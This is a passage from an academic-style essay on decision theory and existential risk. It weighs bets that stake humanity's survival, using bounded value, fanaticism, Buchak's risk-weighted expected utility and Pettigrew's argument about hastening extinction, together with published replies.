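Another response is to treat ruin as a loss that no gain can offset. The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb has said that "the presence of ruin does not allow cost-benefit analyses" (quoted in HdM Stuttgart's *Ergodicity and the Revolutionizing of Systems*, 2021). In 2014 he and four co-authors applied this idea to public policy, arguing for reserving the precautionary principle for harms that could spread through the whole system and cause irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. On that basis they opposed genetically modified crops but did not apply the principle to nuclear power, whose accidents they considered more local.

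Part of their case is that small risks accumulate. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, so a society that repeatedly accepts risks of this size is likely to destroy itself eventually. This is a good reason to assess a policy by its total risk over time, but anyone calculating expected value over the same period would do that too.

The value of the lost future also explains much of what seems special about ruin. Suppose a technology would double the value of the present century but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. A planner who counts only this century accepts it. If she expects a thousand more centuries as good as this one, the expected loss is about ten centuries' worth of value and the expected gain is about one, so she refuses without needing a special principle about ruin.

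Cowen's game is different because winning doubles the future as well as the present. Counting lost opportunities changes the answer only if some of them would not double. Suppose humanity's descendants will someday save a distant civilization from disaster, whether they come from one Earth or two. If saving it is worth B Earths, declining the flip is worth 1 + B and playing is worth 0.51 × (2 + B), so declining is better whenever B is more than about 0.04. A risk-neutral planner should therefore refuse the 51 percent flip if even a small part of what she expects from the future would not double. If that part is small, a slightly higher chance of winning would change her mind, but someone who treats ruin as unacceptable would still refuse.

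A strict rule against gambling with extinction also has practical advantages. Estimates of very small risks are often wrong. If engineers put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that they have made a mistake and the true figure is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times their estimate. People who stand to gain from a project are also likely to underestimate its dangers. The rule protects against both problems, though neither arises with Cowen's stipulated odds.

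The strict rule gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of ruin. Suppose a government must decide whether to close a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. A leak might cause a pandemic, but without the research a natural pandemic might be harder to stop. If either pandemic could cause extinction, the rule forbids both keeping the laboratory open and closing it.

Always choosing the option with the lowest risk of ruin would require humanity to accept permanent poverty if that reduced the chance of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000. Ignoring risks below some threshold avoids that result, but many acts that each fall below the threshold can add up to a large risk. For example, ten thousand independent acts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, together have a 63 percent chance of doing so.

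A defender of the principle might reply that familiar risks deserve more trust than new ones. Our species has survived natural hazards for about 300,000 years, so the chance that nature will wipe us out in any given century is probably well below 1 percent. No comparable record exists for new technologies, which is a good reason to assign them a higher probability of disaster than their makers do. But the government still has to decide how much survival is worth compared with a cure or a richer society, and so how much extra risk to accept in return for them.

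## Whether the value of the future can double

How much extinction risk is worth accepting depends partly on how much better the world could become. Cowen fixed the prize in his game at exactly double. He set aside Bankman-Fried's caveat, raised on Conversations with Tyler, that people might have settled the second Earth anyway. In a real gamble, that possibility could change whether the bet is worth taking.

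Suppose people will eventually settle every planet they can reach, and that this long-run future is worth 99 times as much as everything that happens on Earth before then. The total value is then 100 Earths' worth. If winning adds an inhabited planet that settlers would have reached anyway, the total rises only to about 101. Even a planner who is risk-neutral about total welfare would need a 99 percent chance of winning to take the bet.

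A second Earth could also be a backup. Suppose almost all value lies in the long-run future, and each Earth has an independent chance s of surviving long enough to bring it about. With two Earths, the chance that at least one survives is s(2 − s), so winning multiplies the expected value by 2 − s. If s is one half, winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo, and a 51 percent flip is worth about 0.77 times the status quo. The flip is favourable only if s is below about 4 percent, so a planner should take it only if she thinks humanity is very unlikely to survive long enough without it.

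If the two Earths are in separate universes, a copy doubles total welfare but may not double value. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that a future of identical lives could lose almost all its value if diversity matters. On that view, an exact copy of the Earth would add less value than the original.

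The expected value of the future can double without any possible outcome getting better. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of a good future and otherwise goes extinct. A technology that removed the danger would double the expected value by making the good future certain. A gamble that gave a 51 percent chance of obtaining that technology, and otherwise caused extinction, would raise the chance of the good future from 50 to 51 percent. If we ignore the value of the years before the danger strikes, the square-root agent and the agent who squares probabilities would both accept, because the gamble makes the same good outcome more likely. They could still refuse to risk a secure good future for a chance of one twice as good.

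Some defenders of the flip say that people refuse it because they picture too small a prize. Twice as many people, or twice as much happiness for the people alive today, would not be nearly enough to double the value of the whole future. Doubling it might mean that nobody ages, everyone is far wiser and almost nobody suffers. Many people would at least consider risking the world for that.

Defenders of the bet are right that our intuitions about "twice as good" are poor. But Cowen specified a second Earth, not a better one, and Bankman-Fried defended playing for that. If "double" instead means whatever prize would make a fair coin flip break even, then by definition anyone should accept a fair flip for slightly more than double, and the question is then whether such a prize exists. One version of this defence concedes that such prizes might run out, because once every kind of flourishing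 mind exists, another copy adds almost nothing, and no prize would justify risking everything.

### The threshold

That concession amounts to bounded value, the view that the goodness of the world has a ceiling it can approach but not pass. Set the ceiling at 1 and extinction at 0, and let v be the expected value of humanity's present prospects, including the risks it already faces. A bet wins with probability p and leads to a future worth w, and otherwise everyone dies. Its expected value is pw, so it is worth taking only if

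pw > v, or p > v/w.

Since w cannot exceed 1, no such bet is worth taking unless p is greater than v.

An optimist might put v at 0.6. Doubling is then impossible, because it would require a future worth 1.2. She should refuse Cowen's 51 percent flip whatever the prize, because she needs a chance above 60 percent even if the prize is a perfect world. If the prize is worth 0.8, she needs more than 75 percent.

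A pessimist who puts v at 0.1 can still double it to 0.2. The 51 percent flip is worth 0.102 to her, so she accepts. She would also accept an 11 percent chance of a perfect world with an 89 percent chance that everyone dies. A ceiling therefore makes optimists cautious but does not stop pessimists from accepting very long odds.

The ceiling also ends repeated play. The pessimist can win three times, moving from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8, but after that no prize is large enough to justify another 51 percent flip. Her chance of getting that far is only about 13 percent, but she is no longer certain to destroy the world eventually.

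Losing might be worse than extinction, for example if it led to a permanent and brutal dictatorship. If the losing outcome is worth −d, the condition for a perfect prize becomes

p > (v + d)/(1 + d).

When the worst outcome is as bad as the best is good (d = 1), the pessimist needs a 55 percent chance and the optimist needs an 80 percent chance.

This arithmetic requires only that some outcome is the best available, not that there is a moral ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the "best feasible future", which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A total utilitarian who thinks more flourishing is always better still faces a practical ceiling, because humanity can reach only so many galaxies. Cowen's separate universe raises that practical ceiling but not a moral one.

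MacAskill and Moorhouse also define value in terms of such gambles. On their scale, a future is worth 0.6 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. The threshold follows from this definition, so, as with Broome's scale of welfare, someone who scores the present at 0.6 can't give that score as her reason for refusing a gamble. She needs some other reason to think the future will be close to the best possible or far from it. They add that a person might rank a gamble above a safe future and still think it wrong to impose that risk on others.

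### How good a surviving future would be

MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but that we should expect a surviving future to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible one. If we take these limits as point estimates, v is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Eliminating the risk of extinction would add 0.02 to v, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. The table gives his three illustrative pairs of figures and the equivalent chance of the best feasible future for each.

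| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from perfecting the future relative to gain from ensuring survival | Break-even chance of the best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times | 8% |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times | 4.75% |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times | 0.99% |

The last row describes someone who is almost sure that humanity will survive, yet would maximize expected value by choosing a 1 percent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. MacAskill draws a much milder conclusion, that improving futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly the same priority as preventing extinction, since improving them is probably harder. He recommends keeping options open and reducing the concentration of power, neither of which requires risking anyone's survival.

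His low estimate rests partly on scale. He and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy and free lives, with no war and little animal suffering. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, and the common-sense utopia far less. They also think that the best uses of resources produce much more value than almost any others, so settling every galaxy would not be enough unless the resources were also used well.

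They also argue that one serious mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. People might mistreat digital minds, ban the most valuable experiences, or let a few people claim most of space. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is about 0.03, about a fifteenth of the 0.48 for an excellent future at the 99.9th percentile.

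The model's result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about space. If all five factors always took the same value, the average product would be one sixth, more than five times the average under independence. The true figure is probably between the two, since competence and moral care help with many problems but don't guarantee success at any of them.

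*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that a product of positive factors leaves out futures worse than extinction. Including them would lower v. If the 80 percent chance of survival included a 10 percent chance of a future worth −0.5, and the other 70 percent were still worth 0.1 on average, v would fall from 0.08 to 0.02. If v fell below zero, the calculation would favour extinction. The paper also argues that MacAskill understates his conclusion, because with hundreds of factors the average future might achieve less than a billionth of a billionth of the value of the best. The arithmetic works only if hundreds of factors each matter enough and are unrelated to one another.

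The Effective Altruism Forum featured the essays in April 2026 (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter who appears to be Moorhouse warned that these fractions can mislead. A future worth 1/100,000 as much as the best one might sound barren, but our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the scale. If a scale gives a wonderful and secure world almost the same value as extinction, someone who would refuse to gamble that world away has good grounds to think that value doesn't grow in proportion to resources.

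### The devil's tickets

Rejecting a ceiling on value also leads to difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

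Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, meaning that for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger payoff is worth pursuing at that probability instead. It may be *timid*, meaning that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may violate transitivity, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Someone who maximizes expected value is reckless if value has no ceiling and timid if it has one.

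A person with a ceiling should refuse every further swap once the years on her ticket are worth more than 99.9 percent of that ceiling. The next ticket has 0.999 times the current one's chance of working, and if it works it can't be worth more than the ceiling of 1. Before that point she may accept many swaps.

Recklessness has even stranger consequences. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory can rank a gamble of the St Petersburg type above every one of its possible results. Given very weak further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. Bankman-Fried did not know how to deal with infinite values but thought they were too relevant to ignore.

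A planner who treated any probability below one in 100,000 as zero, instead of accepting a ceiling on value, would still commit herself to 17 rounds of Cowen's game. If he offered the rounds one at a time, she would never stop, because each flip has a 51 percent chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas consider a more careful version, which ignores the most extreme results of each gamble except to break ties. Under that version, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life.

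### What a ceiling costs

A ceiling on value can imply extreme caution even at ordinary odds. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years bring a person very close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas compare two fair coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can outweigh them.

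A ceiling on value can still favor long shots, as the example of the pessimist showed. Beckstead and Thomas give a gentler example. The inhabitants of a utopia believe that their history was good too, but they can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that their ancestors hid terrible suffering. If their history was good, the world is already near its ceiling, so helping everyone alive adds very little value. If the theory is true, helping a few people adds much more. So a policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true might be better than one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

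The most serious problem is that the value of an act depends on lives it cannot affect. Suppose a certain event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and if it does, a distant galaxy will contain a population large enough to bring the universe to 99.9 percent of its maximum possible value on its own. Option C creates an even larger population here if the same event happens. Option B creates a population here the size of the distant one if a different event happens, which has a 1 percent chance and occurs only when the distant galaxy is empty.

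C adds at most 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 in expected value, while B adds about 0.01. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling therefore chooses B, although C is fifty times as likely to succeed and creates more people. If the distant galaxy were certain to be empty, C would be about fifty times as good as B. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has implications of this kind, with arbitrarily large differences, unless it discounts distant lives.

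The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) uses similar reasoning to defend what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It starts with a donor who has $2,000. She can pay for bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Most people find it absurd to choose the research, and Wilkinson admits that he shares this intuition.

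He argues that such intuitions deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought a medical operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept even less plausible conclusions. Such a person's choice between charities may depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, because that affects how close the world's value is to its upper limit. She may also prefer the safe option now while knowing that she would prefer the risky one whatever she learned about the remote past.

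Some people who put a ceiling on value can avoid some of these problems. Anyone who maximizes expected utility avoids the last one, because if they would prefer the risky option whatever they learned, its expected utility is already higher. If each extra unit of welfare also closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling, a known amount of past welfare is irrelevant, because it shrinks the value of every option by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. But this doesn't help with the distant galaxy, whose population depends on the same event as the option being judged.

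Even if Wilkinson's argument succeeds, it does not justify Cowen's game. Fanaticism requires only that, for any given odds, some prize is large enough to be worth the gamble, and double may not be enough. The square-root agent has no ceiling and is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but she refuses a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and accepts a 51 percent chance of quadrupling it. The pessimist has a ceiling but accepts the doubling. Defenders of the 51 percent flip need value to keep growing in proportion to the number of good lives, at least up to two Earths, which is a much more specific claim than the absence of a ceiling.

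### Where the ceiling applies

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe would probably not stop anyone from accepting a bet that staked only the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the universe is probably vast and may contain a huge number of other civilizations. Humanity's contribution would then be so small that the curve is almost straight over the relevant range. On the curve just described, a 51 percent chance of gaining one Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing one is a favourable bet as long as it takes more than 25 Earths' worth of welfare to close 63 percent of the gap to the ceiling. In a universe with trillions of inhabited planets, any ceiling that left room for improvement would easily meet that condition.

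To refuse the bet, someone would need to put a low ceiling on the difference that humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this view conflicts with stochastic dominance. It also has to specify how good and bad things combine. If each has its own limit, one star system's worth of suffering among the 10²² stars within reach could cancel more than half the value of an otherwise perfect future. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this to show how hard a near-ideal future would be to reach on such a view. If the view instead subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, a million galaxies of misery balanced by enough happiness would count as no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia would make the total nearly ideal. They count this against the view, because they think so small a change in the balance should not matter so much. But someone who believes that good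 lives can fully compensate for bad ones has already accepted most of what is strange about this result.

### Uncertainty about the ceiling

Few people are certain whether value has a ceiling, and this uncertainty affects what they should do. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two strategies for humanity. The safety-focused strategy gives a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, 5 percent of a near-best future and 5 percent of extinction. The upside-focused strategy gives a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, 20 percent of extinction and 10 percent of a dystopia. The table scores both strategies with the illustrative values from elsewhere in their essay, treating the near-best future as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst.

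| View of value | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Safety-focused strategy | Upside-focused strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling and no floor | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling but no floor | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | about −999 |

If someone gives each view a third of her confidence and averages the scores, the safety-focused strategy wins easily. This averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, an assumption that MacAskill and Moorhouse reject. In the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. With this averaging, anyone who learned of the discovery would have had to give the view without a ceiling less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices of a familiar size, merely because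 there was more to gain.

If she instead adjusts each view so that its scores have the same spread, the strategies come out almost equal, with safety slightly ahead. If she assumes that the views agree about how bad suffering is, the upside-focused strategy wins by a wide margin, because far more is at stake on the view without a ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw no firm conclusion about which method is right. Beckstead and Thomas find that if she handles this uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, any confidence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too. So an altruist who is unsure about the ceiling can't become moderately cautious just by averaging, and must decide how much a theory's enormous stakes should count in its favour.

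## Risk-weighted decision theory and bets with humanity's survival

A planner who thinks value has no ceiling can still be cautious if she gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is the best-known theory of this kind. The agent who squares probabilities was following it when she refused Cowen's game. The case for the theory begins with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) presents this pattern as choices between gambles on a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

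| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, because B guarantees a million. They also tend to prefer C to D, because both will probably pay nothing and C has the bigger prize. No utility function for money fits both preferences. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A and B, so an expected-utility maximizer who prefers B must prefer an 11 percent chance of $1 million to a 10 percent chance of $5 million. That is the choice between D and C, so she should also prefer D.

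The Allais choices violate the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. Buchak thinks a rational person can violate the principle, because whether an option guarantees a prize depends on all the tickets together.

### The formula

List a gamble's possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and let pₖ be the probability of getting at least uₖ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

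u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The risk function r takes a probability and returns a weight. It must give 0 for an impossibility and 1 for a certainty, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-avoidant, because less likely improvements lose a larger share of their weight.

Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2. An agent who squares probabilities scores B at 1 and A at 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901, so she prefers B. She scores C at 2 × 0.10², or 0.02, and D at 0.11², or 0.0121, so she prefers C.

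With squaring, a gamble's score equals the average result of running it twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. In Cowen's game, both runs must win for the kept result to be a win, so this agent scores playing at 0.52, against 1 for declining, and needs a winning chance of about 71 percent to play.

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) defends this freedom to choose a risk function with the example of someone who could leave a dull job worth 4 to join a start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of a result worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximizer joins. Someone whose risk function squares probabilities values it at 3.10 and stays. In Buchak's view, the value and probability of each result don't settle how to combine them into one value, and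 averaging by probability is only one way. A person also has to decide how much to give up in good scenarios for safety in bad ones.

She does set limits on which preferences are reasonable. Someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent but is unreasonable, just as it would be unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

Regret is a rival explanation of the Allais choices. Someone who turns down a certain million and ends up with nothing feels worse than someone who never had the option. If we count that feeling as part of the outcome, expected utility theory can allow both choices. But if regret explains the Allais choices, they don't support caution about bets that risk extinction, because nobody would be left to feel regret.

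### Choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown

Buchak's theory permits caution but doesn't require it. Someone who takes the square root of probabilities instead of squaring them counts as equally rational, and she would play Cowen's game whenever the chance of winning is above 25 percent. Anyone who defends refusing the game therefore needs a reason why someone choosing for everyone should use a cautious risk function.

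Buchak looks for one behind the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both proposed, in different ways, that the principles for a fair society are those a person would choose without knowing which member of it she would be. A society then resembles a gamble, with people in place of possible outcomes. Suppose a policy leaves 20 percent of people at 1, 50 percent at 4, 29 percent at 6 and 1 percent at 7, as in the start-up example, while an alternative leaves everyone at 4. Harsanyi would choose the policy because its average is higher, at 4.01. Rawls would consider only the worst off and choose equality. Buchak also chooses equality if she squares the proportions, but she gives everyone's interests some weight, so a large enough gain for the better off could change her mind.

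Her argument also relies on the principle that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for an acquaintance, where knowing that most people like chocolate is a good enough reason to buy chocolate. Knowing that most people would take a certain risk is not a good enough reason to impose it on someone who might belong to a sizable minority who would refuse. She later applied the principle to climate policy, arguing that decisions that mainly affect future generations should be very cautious.

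Buchak thinks it reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the worse half of possible results as about the better half, which gives an even chance a weight of one sixth. If the risk function is a power of the probability, a planner at this limit needs about a 76 percent chance of winning to play Cowen's game. So the principle would comfortably rule out a 51 percent flip, but not a 90 percent one.

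Other philosophers reject the argument from the veil. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that it leads to choices that everyone affected would reject and choices that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Buchak is not entitled to assume that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The default to extreme caution is also doubtful on its own. It would forbid us to take a risk for an acquaintance if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that she would refuse it, which seems far too strict.

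### When survival is the gamble

In Cowen's game, extinction is the worst possible outcome, so a cautious planner avoids it. But survival is also a gamble, because the future could be worse than extinction. Suppose, for simplicity, that survival brings a 60 percent chance of a happy future worth +1 and a 40 percent chance of a miserable one worth −1, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +0.2, so a planner who is risk-neutral about total welfare prefers it. A planner who squares the probability of the happy future values survival at −1 + 0.36 × 2 = −0.28, and so prefers extinction.

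Pettigrew (2022) uses this to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that protect and improve the long-run future, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* He imagines a donor who can leave things as they are, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. Either donation changes the probabilities of the other futures in proportion. He measures value in years of extremely happy life, and a billion years of misery counts as negative.

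The table gives his assumptions. The last column shows the weight each future receives if the risk function is p raised to the power 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring p.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but short | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
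| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and their values are equal and opposite, so the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion expected years of extremely happy life. Saving a hundred young children adds about 7,000 ordinary years. But the cautious donor gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the happy one, so she would rather give to the Quiet End Foundation than do nothing, and would rather do nothing than give to the Happy Future Fund. Her caution is not extreme by everyday standards, since she values a 50% chance of 100 units as much as about 35 units for certain.

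Pettigrew argues that the conclusion may apply even to donors who are not cautious. He describes eight climbers roped together. Their leader must decide whether to go on, at the risk of a fall that would injure them all, and she can't consult the others. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree about the odds and about how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice might harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious. This rule is weaker than Buchak's default, and it would allow a government to build nuclear power stations even if a cautious few objected. But most people are risk-averse, so he thinks the combined attitude might well be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

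He does not offer this as advice. In the paper's final section, he writes of his overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." He hopes readers will think harder about how risk should affect moral choices, without redirecting their donations or abandoning effective altruism. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's account of value or the idea that only consequences matter.

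Pettigrew shows that the ranking holds under large changes in the chance of extinction and in how much a donation can alter it, but it is less robust to other changes. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, with no matching loss in the miserable one, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 might switch to the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, even eight times the value would not be enough. The chance of a miserable future matters more. If it were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, even someone who squares probabilities would prefer the Happy Future Fund, because the ordinary benefits of a mediocre future would then outweigh the danger. Nobody can estimate this probability to within a factor of a hundred, so a cautious donor can't use the model to choose between the funds.

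### Whose caution counts

Pettigrew's stronger conclusion, which applies to everyone, depends on a duty to respect other people's attitudes to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see little reason to accept such a duty, except for elected representatives and legal proxies. On Buchak's account, an attitude to risk is a judgment about how to pursue one's goals, and it is unclear why a stranger who wants to promote someone's welfare should adopt that person's judgment.

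They offer a simpler explanation of the climbers case, which is that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explanation also fits other cases better. A surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know how cautious he is in general. Pettigrew's principle would apparently forbid this, because the patient might be very cautious.

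A two-person version of the Allais choices shows why it is difficult to respect these attitudes. Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer B to A and C to D. One policy gives Afryea gamble B and Beom-seok gamble C, and another gives Afryea A and Beom-seok D. Both people prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies result in the same pair of prizes, differing at most in who gets which. If ticket 100 comes up, for example, one person gets $1 million and the other gets nothing under either policy. An impartial planner who cares only about how things turn out should therefore be indifferent between the policies.

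Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take this to suggest that people's preferences about risk don't show what is in their interest. Mogensen concludes that anyone who wants to respect those preferences must choose the policy with B and C, and so must care about something other than the value of outcomes. Pettigrew's method applies a combined risk function to total welfare, so it ranks the two policies equally, even though both people prefer the same one.

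In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replied that a planner need not justify the choice itself to the people affected. On this view, morality settles how good each outcome is and evidence settles the probabilities, but neither settles the risk function, so the planner should use the risk functions of the people affected. Mogensen answers that if only good outcomes matter morally, a planner has no moral reason to prefer one permissible risk function to another. A duty to use other people's must come from respect for them, and it would be odd for that respect to ignore what they both want. Mogensen seems right, because the argument for hastening extinction was supposed to follow from caring only about total welfare, and it now needs a separate duty of respect that supports a different way of choosing.

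### People who might never exist

A planner could try to respect everyone's attitude to risk by adding up each person's risk-weighted expected welfare. Mogensen argues that this doesn't work when a choice affects who exists. A person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so she has no expected welfare, risk-weighted or otherwise. Counting only the people who are certain to exist would leave out almost everyone in the long-run future.

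He also considers a more elaborate rule, which ranks each possible population by its members' risk-weighted prospects if that population exists, and then takes the risk-weighted average over populations. This rule gives absurd results. In an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, two gambles differ only in that one adds a person with a life worth living in one of three equally likely states. The rule values the gamble without her at 6.67 and the one with her at 4.56. Adding her makes the populations in two of the states the same, so the rule treats those states as a single event and averages within it first, which applies risk weighting to their members a second time.

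Future people's attitudes to risk may also depend on what we do. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other.

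One solution is to judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people it would create. But suppose a parent can raise a child in a quiet suburb or a busy city. The child has the same even chance of a happy or unhappy life in both places, but either life would be slightly better in the suburb. Growing up in the suburb makes children cautious, and growing up in the city makes them risk-loving. The city then scores higher, although it is worse whether the child's life is happy or unhappy. Choices about humanity's survival raise the same problem, since a happy society and a tyranny would probably produce people with quite different attitudes to risk.

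These objections are strong against the claim that everyone should choose cautiously on future people's behalf, but they do not affect a planner who is cautious on her own account.

### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that hastening extinction would be a poor way for a cautious planner to avoid misery. She could instead work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a happy or mediocre one is always better than shifting it to extinction.

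A supporter of the Quiet End Foundation could reply that such dangers are hard to remove for good, while extinction is permanent. But a quiet end is hardly feasible, because nearly everyone would have to stop having children. Even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail, because his plan needs complete compliance and no accidents. The realistic routes to extinction are nuclear or biological war, catastrophic climate change and the reckless development of advanced AI. Any of these might leave survivors in a much worse world, and AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone. Trying to cause extinction could therefore make the miserable future more likely.

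This reply seems decisive in practice. It doesn't show that a cautious planner would be wrong to prefer a painless extinction to survival if those were the only options, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim it does.

### Problems with the theory itself

Someone who violates the sure-thing principle may refuse free information. Suppose that before the agent who prefers gamble B to A chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is below 90. If it is, A and B pay the same. If it isn't, A gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which she scores at 1.65, and B gives a certain $1 million, which she scores at 1, so she would take A. Accepting the information would therefore give her A's results in every case, and because she currently ranks A below B, she would refuse it.

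Kowalczyk and Venkatesh report that Buchak defends avoiding information on the grounds that it might be misleading. They describe a case about survival where this defence doesn't apply. There is a 30 percent chance that all civilizations become dystopias, worth −100 per planet, and a 70 percent chance that they all become utopias, worth 100 per planet. An agent who squares probabilities scores one planet's gamble at −2, so she prefers extinction on Earth. She can choose extinction now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting humanity prevent civilization from arising on a second planet as well.

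If she acts now, the second planet's gamble goes ahead, and the score is −2. If she waits, there is a 15 percent chance of a dystopia on the second planet, a 50 percent chance that neither planet has a civilization and a 35 percent chance of a utopia, for a score of −15.5. She therefore acts now, even though this gives up the chance to stop a gamble that she thinks nobody should take. Waiting halves the probabilities of utopia and dystopia, but it cuts the weight on utopia by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12, and the weight on dystopia by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.28.

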